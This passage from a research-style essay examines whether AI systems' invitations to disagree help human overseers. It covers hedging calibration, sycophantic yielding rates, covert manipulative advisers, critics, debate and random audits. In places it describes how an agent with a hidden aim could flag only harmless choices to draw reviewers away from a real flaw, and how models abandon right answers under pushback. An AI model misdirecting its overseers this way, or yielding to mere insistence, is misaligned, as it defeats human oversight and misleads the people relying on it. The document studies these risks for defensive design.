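A model can learn humble phrases without learning when to use them. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how often models hedged unprompted. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% compared with 40.2%), but three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. As a way to detect errors, hedging had an AUROC of only 56%, where 50% is chance. If mammography software that was right on 90% of images hedged at the same rates, only about one in five of its hedged answers would be wrong.

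The models did no better at pointing out missing information. Some questions didn't specify what they referred to, so a model could answer only by making an assumption. Models attempted 471 of these questions and got 52.0% wrong. They first stated an assumption or noted that something was missing in only 27 answers. The agent made the same mistake with the aquarium tickets.

A model can also fail by raising doubts only about things that hardly matter. Software might warn that the patient was positioned slightly off-centre but not mention the irregularity that decides the diagnosis. Grading each claim separately may encourage a similar retreat into vague claims. After the first stage of training, Band and colleagues' biography-writing models were more accurate than a model trained for factual accuracy, and the researchers attribute this to the models making more claims that were vague but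 true. A developer who rewarded the number of justified doubts might likewise get many safe, minor ones. It would be better to reward a doubt only if resolving it could change the overseer's decision.

### Asking for a challenge and then giving way

Suppose the software is right on 80 of 100 images and invites the radiologist to challenge its predictions. The radiologist objects to half of the wrong predictions and a quarter of the right ones. The software accepts every justified objection and half of the mistaken ones, and its prediction after the exchange is the final answer.

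| Software's first prediction | Images | Objections | Predictions changed | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Wrong | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 20 | 80 |

The discussion didn't change the number of right predictions, because the software corrected ten errors but also abandoned ten predictions that were right. If it had kept its right predictions despite the radiologist's mistaken objections, 90 predictions would have been right. Only 60 would have been right if the radiologist had challenged every prediction.

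More generally:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × j × c − a × m × y

Here *a* is the software's initial accuracy. The radiologist challenges a share *j* of its wrong predictions and a share *m* of its right ones. The software then corrects a share *c* of the challenged wrong predictions and abandons a share *y* of the challenged right ones. With a = 80%, c = 100% and y = 50%, the exchange raises accuracy only if the radiologist is more than twice as likely to challenge a wrong prediction as a right one.

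If the software gave in when a radiologist disagreed with it, the record would look as if two judges had agreed, even though the radiologist can keep their own view whatever the software replies.

### How often models yield

Some models do worse than the software in the example. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), researchers pushed back on answers from a Qwen model and a Llama model. The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, respectively, but from a wrong answer to the right one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. At the Qwen model's rates, the 30 objections in the table would reduce accuracy from 80% to about 73%. But a radiologist's justified objection would often come with evidence, so it would presumably lead to more corrections than pushback without evidence.

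Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied eleven frontier models in about 760,000 trials. They showed each model its earlier answer, added one sentence from a user, and asked for the answer again. They repeated the trial without the user's sentence, since models sometimes change their answers anyway. On 240 moral questions, the effect depended heavily on the wording of the user's sentence. The table gives the increase in changed answers, in percentage points.

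| Model | User fairly confidently states the opposite view | User mildly questions the answer without stating a view |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

A developer who tested GPT-5 mini only with mild questions would conclude that it sticks to its answers, but it could still change its diagnosis when a radiologist names a different one. Across ten of the models, the ranking based on stated opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking based on challenges.

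Models were also much easier to move when they were unsure. A stated opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where a model's repeated answers were divided than on those where it always gave the same answer. This complicates designs that invite disagreement only at low confidence, because the model would ask for objections when it is most likely to give in to them. Some of this movement is reasonable, since a person's opinion is evidence and a little evidence should be enough to sway a model that is evenly divided. The moral questions had no agreed right answers, so we can't tell from them how much of the movement was a mistake.

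Arithmetic problems can show whether a model rechecks its answer under pressure or simply gives way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reworked the problem. Under four of the six polite wordings, 70–91% of its replies showed new calculations, compared with 15% when nobody objected. Roughly nine in ten of the recalculated replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to give way without checking. When a user stated the opposite view, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. In one case, it announced a recalculation but showed none, and gave a new wrong result. Counting only changed answers would not reveal this difference between the models.

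Huang and Zhang also found that pressure made Sonnet 4.6 abandon a correct answer only 4 to 6 percentage points more often when they supplied a correct step-by-step solution as its earlier answer, compared with 17 to 32 points when they supplied only the result. But a flawed solution also made the model somewhat less likely to abandon a wrong answer. Written reasoning can therefore help a model resist a mistaken objection, but it can also make the model less likely to accept a justified one.

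Other studies differ on whether a bare "are you sure?" helps. *Not One Belief* found that empty challenges made models abandon right answers to factual questions but did not get them to correct wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that such a challenge can lead a model to correct itself if it has room to reason before answering again, while short replies make sycophancy more likely. Both results may be right, since a model can redo a calculation but gains little from trying again to recall a fact it never learned.

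Training a model never to yield would not solve the problem. *Room to Reconsider* describes research in which adjusting the internal signals linked to sycophancy also reduced agreement with users who were right, and it reports a related effect on self-correction. A model that never yielded would leave the radiologist in the example with none of the ten corrections.

### Testing whether invitations track errors

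A developer could start with cases that have known answers and record the model's prediction before it shows any invitation. The basic measure is how much more often the model invites disagreement when it is wrong:

signal ratio = invitation rate on wrong answers / invitation rate on right answers

A ratio of 1 means the invitations carry no information about errors. The hedges in *Wrong with Confidence* had a ratio of 24.7 / 11.1, or about 2.2. For software that is right 90% of the time, the ratio must be at least 9 for half or more of its invitations to mark an error. The software described earlier, which flagged eight of its ten errors and 12 of its 90 right predictions, had a ratio of 6.

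The test must include enough errors to be informative. At that accuracy, the model would make about a hundred errors on a thousand images, and an invitation rate of 25% measured on those errors could be off by eight or nine points in either direction. The developer should also include tasks unlike those used in training, since the model trained by Damani and colleagues was far less well calibrated on such tasks.

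The developer could catch trivial doubts by resolving each one and checking whether the software's estimate changes. Suppose the software prompts a radiologist to check whether an irregularity appears in the second view. The developer can give the software one version of the case in which the irregularity appears there and one in which it does not. If the two estimates are nearly the same, the doubt is trivial. The developer should also count how often the alternative named in an invitation is the right answer when the prediction is wrong.

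The developer could check abstention in a similar way. Following Kalai and colleagues, it could tell the model to answer only when its confidence is above 50%, 75% or 90%, and measure how accurate its answers are at each threshold. A model that ignored the instruction would answer the same questions at all three thresholds.

Finally, the developer could script objections to both right and wrong predictions. Some would state an opposing view, some would only express doubt, and some would add real evidence, such as a lump found during an examination. To pass, a model should respond to new evidence but not to mere insistence. Repeating each case without the objection, as Huang and Zhang did, would show how often the model changes its answer by chance. The developer should report abandoned right answers separately from corrected wrong ones, and keep these cases out of training so that the model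 cannot learn the script.

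## Whether the objection should come from another system

Some designers think objections to a prediction should not come from the AI that made it. A model that has misread a case will probably still misread it when checking for its own errors, which may be why the alternatives Xu and colleagues tested helped so little when the model was wrong.

An AI that chooses what to flag also partly chooses what the overseer checks. Suppose a coding agent writes a payment system in which one function leaks customers' card numbers. A reviewer who reads all the code evenly has a 20% chance of spotting the leak. If the agent flags some functions, the reviewer has a 50% chance of spotting a leak in those and a 5% chance elsewhere. An honest agent that flagged the leaking function 80% of the time would raise the chance of spotting it to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 41%. An agent with a hidden aim could flag only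 harmless choices, such as the date format, and lower the chance from 20% to 5% while appearing unusually open about its doubts.

This could happen without anyone intending it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that imitating human text and training on evaluators' preferences can give a model goals its designers never specified, and that the model's stated outputs may not reveal these goals. An invitation to disagree is one of those outputs. The tests in the previous section could also miss the problem if the agent withheld its flags in only a few cases.

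### Advisers with a hidden aim

In an experiment published in the journal PNAS in September 2026, Sabour, Liu and colleagues studied how people respond to an AI that is working against them. They asked 233 people to rate four options for a decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. One option was best for the situation described. The participants then talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns and rated the options again.

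One group of participants had a neutral adviser, a second had one with hidden instructions to promote an inferior option, and a third had one with the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post on the experiment, *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the instructions gave the adviser 100 points for steering the person to the promoted option, 50 for any other inferior option and none for the best one.

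An earlier version of the paper, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), reported that participants with misaligned advisers had 5.2 to 8.0 times the neutral group's odds of rating the promoted option above the best one. According to Nonalgorithmic, the published version reports shifts of up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. The psychological tactics did not reliably add to the effect. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called the misaligned advisers helpful, depending on the adviser and the type of decision. For the neutral adviser, the figures were 97.5% for financial decisions and 87.2% for emotional ones.

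The experiment tested covert steering, and it shows that an organisation can't rely on user satisfaction to detect a hidden aim. It does not show that a model can distract people by inviting disagreement, because none of the advisers' instructions concerned such invitations. The decisions were also hypothetical, and some participants mentioned unprompted that the adviser might have an ulterior motive.

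Telling people about a system's aim may not help much either. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points. The effect was no weaker when people were told that the chatbot belonged to a bank and what the bank's interest was. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share by over 20 points, which suggests that a second, honest system might counteract much of the harm.

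### A second opinion

The simplest alternative is to show the overseer another model's answer beside the first. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested this in three experiments where people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. In the first, 428 people saw an AI's answer, and most also saw another person's judgment. The second opinion reduced overreliance on the AI but increased underreliance, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. In the second experiment, with 516 people, the results were similar whether participants were told the opinion came from a person or another AI.

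Their regression shows why accuracy didn't improve. When a second adviser who usually agreed with the AI disagreed with it, a typical participant's chance of following the AI fell by about 24 percentage points if the AI was wrong (from 79% to 55%) and by about 20 if it was right (from 87% to 67%). People treated the disagreement as a reason to doubt the AI, but it did little to help them work out who was right. Many may not have tried, since half finished 20 reviews of nearly 300 words each in under three minutes.

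In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once relied less on the AI's wrong answers, without rejecting more of its right ones, than similar people who had no such option. This held only when the second adviser usually agreed with the AI. People who ask for advice may differ from those who don't in ways the comparison missed, so the result is promising but not firm.

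Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested larger panels. Their 348 participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed-daters wanted to meet again. They gave an initial answer, then saw advice from one, three or five AI models, each right 70% of the time. Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one on the income task (73.7% compared with 70.6%) and the dating task (68% compared with 64%), but not significantly so on reoffending. Five advisers brought no further benefit. Even with three advisers, participants on the dating task would have done slightly better by copying a single adviser every time.

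The table shows what happened with three advisers when a participant's first answer conflicted with the majority.

| Task | Kept a right answer against a unanimous panel | Kept it when one adviser dissented | Switched to a right unanimous panel | Switched when one adviser dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

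A single dissenter made people much more willing to stand by their answers, whether right or wrong. Some extra caution about the panel's advice was reasonable, because the dissent arose naturally and a divided panel is more likely to be wrong than a unanimous one. But people's final accuracy on these conflicts was no higher with a dissenter than without, and on the income task it was significantly lower. When five advisers split three to two, seeing their advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task.

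### A model told to object

A designer can guarantee dissent by instructing a second model to argue against every prediction. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes earlier research in which a language model played devil's advocate in group decisions, arguing against either an AI's recommendation or the majority's opinion.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) provides data for estimating the effect of a persistent objector. In part of the experiment, people judged whether a claim about COVID-19 was true, then questioned a single GPT-4o adviser that argued for an assigned answer. When the adviser opposed their first answer, people corrected 74.7% of wrong answers but also abandoned 50.7% of right ones.

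People were therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to yield to a justified objection as to a mistaken one. By the earlier break-even condition, an adviser that always objected would raise accuracy only if people's first answers were right less than about 60% of the time. In the experiment, 62.8% of answers were right before the adviser objected and 58.7% were right afterwards. If an AI's predictions are right 90% of the time, an objector like this could make accuracy much worse.

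Research on human groups gives another reason for doubt. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared sincere dissenters with people assigned to play devil's advocate, and found that sincere dissent led groups to more and better solutions. In related work, people who faced an assigned advocate tended to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

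Whether this carries over to AI depends on why sincerity matters. If people take dissenters seriously for risking unpopularity, a model has little to offer, since it risks nothing. If sincere dissenters do better because they have noticed something, a model that reaches a different diagnosis on its own could have much of the same value. A model told to object every time would not, because it would object even when it had found nothing wrong. Its arguments might still be useful, but the overseer would have to judge them on their merits alone.

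The evidence on AI advice is mixed. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, the content of a second opinion mattered more than whether it supposedly came from a person. The assigned advisers in the COVID-19 experiment were persuasive, though they moved people towards wrong answers as well as right ones. Nemeth measured how well people thought, which is different from whether they changed their minds. A direct test would show overseers the same objection, telling some that the model had reached it independently and others that the model had been told to object.

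An artificial devil's advocate may also make it easier for people to speak up. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said it made them feel less alone in disagreeing. That support could matter in a hospital where a trainee hesitates to contradict both the software and a senior radiologist. However, junior participants in the study described its influence on decisions as subtle, and one thought the extra effort was not worthwhile if the outcome would be the same.

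### Trained critics

A trained critic looks for specific errors and can report nothing when it finds none. Developers can train one by planting known errors in otherwise good work and rewarding the critic for finding them. In 2024, OpenAI researchers built critics that commented on code written by other models. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), the critics caught more bugs than unaided people did and found errors in training data that people had rated flawless. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases.

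The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone, so they evidently rejected some of its false alarms. This is better evidence that people checked what they were told than most experiments with second opinions provide, perhaps because a programmer can often test whether a reported bug exists.

Reviewers of scientific papers show a similar trade-off. *PRISM* (2026) compared AI reviewers with individual human reviewers. The most thorough AI system found 64.4% of the known critical flaws, compared with 31.1% for human reviews, and about 3.6% of the flaws it reported were invalid. Another system's reported flaws were invalid 16.2% of the time. The true rates of invalid flaws are probably higher, because the checking method was biased toward accepting reported flaws. The rates would also be higher for a critic checking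 software that is usually right, because there would be fewer real errors to find.

OpenAI now uses a critic in its daily work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that AI systems produce code faster than people can thoroughly check it. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz (2025) reports that the critic reviews every code change proposed inside the company, and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. The critic works much better when it has access to the whole codebase instead of only the changed lines.

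According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), the developers chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms so that programmers would keep paying attention. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the critic's comments. That figure doesn't show how many comments were correct, because a programmer may accept a mistaken suggestion or ignore a good one. The positive reactions are weak evidence too, since most people in the PNAS experiment liked advisers that misled them. Trębacz names overreliance on the critic as a new risk and warns that models may learn to get past its checks.

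### Two models arguing before a judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, which would give the honest side an advantage. If mammography software gave a scan the all-clear, one model would defend that result and another would argue that the scan showed a tumour. Each could point out weaknesses in the other's evidence.

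Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that short debates about a text did not help judges in early experiments. In later experiments, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Without that advantage, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered directly.

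Rahman and colleagues tested both debates and single advisers. The 68 judges, who held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19, completed 448 sessions of each kind. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after sessions with one adviser. The next table shows whether judges were catching errors or were simply persuaded.

| Judge's confidence at the start | Right answers abandoned, one adviser | Right answers abandoned, debate | Wrong answers corrected, one adviser | Wrong answers corrected, debate |
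|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40.7% | 11.8% | 53.6% | 61.5% |
| Moderate | 35.6% | 20.2% | 46.5% | 50.0% |
| Strong | 26.7% | 13.1% | 41.9% | 33.3% |

Debate did not make judges significantly more likely to correct wrong answers at any level of confidence. Its advantage was that judges abandoned far fewer right answers, presumably because someone was there to defend them. Judges with moderate or strong confidence were about 2.5 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. That ratio is enough to raise accuracy if fewer than about 71% of first answers are right. If 90% are right, the ratio has to be above 9.

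The judges' stated confidence also remained a poor guide to whether they were right. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after single advisers, while always reporting 50% would have scored 0.25. No group read the debaters' sources without the arguments, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the evidence alone.

Carro and colleagues tested a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, on little-known scientific and technological topics. Across five experiments with 507 people, judges who read a debate improved significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy, while judges with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's improvement looks larger than it is because that group started below the 50% expected from guessing. Final accuracy differed by only about nine points between the groups, and the percentages imply that they had roughly 92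 and 80 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

Voting among several judges after the debate, with more weight given to confident judges, produced the highest accuracy, raising it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy. Among the judges who read debates, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of those who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A hospital could therefore accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to a specialist, though only about 28% of judges were that confident.

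Replacing the human judge with a weaker model worked less reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Debate also produces a false objection whenever the original prediction is right, because one debater must argue against it. It is therefore better to use debate for predictions that are already in doubt than for every prediction.

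### Shared errors, extra cost and lost information

A separate system is useful only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two models each correctly classify 90 out of 100 images as cancer or no cancer, and the overseer investigates whenever they disagree.

| | Unrelated errors | Six of ten errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| First model's errors that the second disputes | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| First model's right predictions that the second disputes | 9 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
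| Errors on which both models agree | 1 | 6 |

In both cases, half the disagreements mark an error by the first model. But when the models share most of their errors, the second model agrees with six of the first model's mistakes, and this looks like independent confirmation. OpenAI's code reviewer is particularly vulnerable to this problem, since Trębacz says the reviewer and the code generator are parts of the same Codex model. Giving one model both roles can still help, because checking a finished answer is a different task from producing it, but it offers little protection against a shared blind spot or a shared hidden aim.

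Using models from different companies is a partial remedy. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels that mixed several models and personas, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies. Judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones in the uniform panels, while the reverse was true in the mixed panels.

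The systems may also need different sources. *The Illusion of Choice* tested AI systems that retrieved planted documents and were instructed to reframe the evidence. These systems reduced people's accuracy by up to 50 percentage points, and the accuracy of AI agents deciding for them by up to 28. A second model that read the same planted documents could also be misled.

The time people spend on debates is probably a bigger burden than the extra computation. Each session in the COVID-19 experiment took about 11 minutes, so debating 100 mammograms would occupy a radiologist for more than 18 hours. A critic that comments only when it finds a specific problem would take much less time, and an organisation could keep debates for rare, high-stakes decisions.

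A stronger objection is that the predicting model may be the only one with the information that explains its uncertainty. If mammography software rates a cyst at 52% and a tumour at 48%, a second model that receives only "cyst" cannot determine how close the decision was. The software can pass on its probabilities, but the second model still has no direct access to the processing that produced them. The software's own explanation of that processing may also be inaccurate. An organisation can therefore keep the software's invitations to disagree and test them with the methods from the previous section, while choosing some checks independently of them.

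### Building distrust into the institution

The legal scholar Johann Laux makes a related argument about human overseers in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). Laux observes that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. Democracies deal with the same problem in officials through elections, courts and divided powers. These safeguards are designed on the assumption that any official may fail, which gives citizens better grounds for trusting the system as a whole.

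Laux derives six principles for AI oversight:

- justification, including evidence that the overseers can do the job;
- periodic mandates, such as rotating the auditors so that they don't become dependent on a developer;
- collective decisions, as on a jury;
- limits on each institution's powers;
- rights to appeal and to hold overseers to account;
- transparency about how oversight works and how well it performs.

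Rotating auditors makes them harder to capture but gives them less time to learn a complex system. Groups can cancel out or amplify individual biases. Laux notes that the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches may guard against bad motives, but that combining judgments would bring little benefit without a third person.

Laux distrusts human overseers, so applying the argument to models extends it. The reasoning carries over fairly well, because an organisation often cannot verify a model's competence or aims any better than a person's. The organisation could use a critic from another supplier, replace it from time to time, and publish how many real and false problems the critic reports. It should also measure whether the people reading those reports make better decisions, because a hospital's radiologists, for example, could end up deferring to the critic as well.

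The organisation can also choose some of the decisions to check without relying on any model. Suppose an agent steers five decisions a month towards a bad outcome and never flags them. If people review a random 10% of unflagged decisions and recognise half of the bad ones they see, each bad decision has a 5% chance of discovery. The chance of finding at least one is 23% in a month (1 − 0.95⁵) and 95% in a year (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). That is too slow where a single decision could be catastrophic, so those decisions need a separate check every time. For the rest, the agent can't avoid scrutiny by choosing what to flag, provided it can't predict which decisions people will review.
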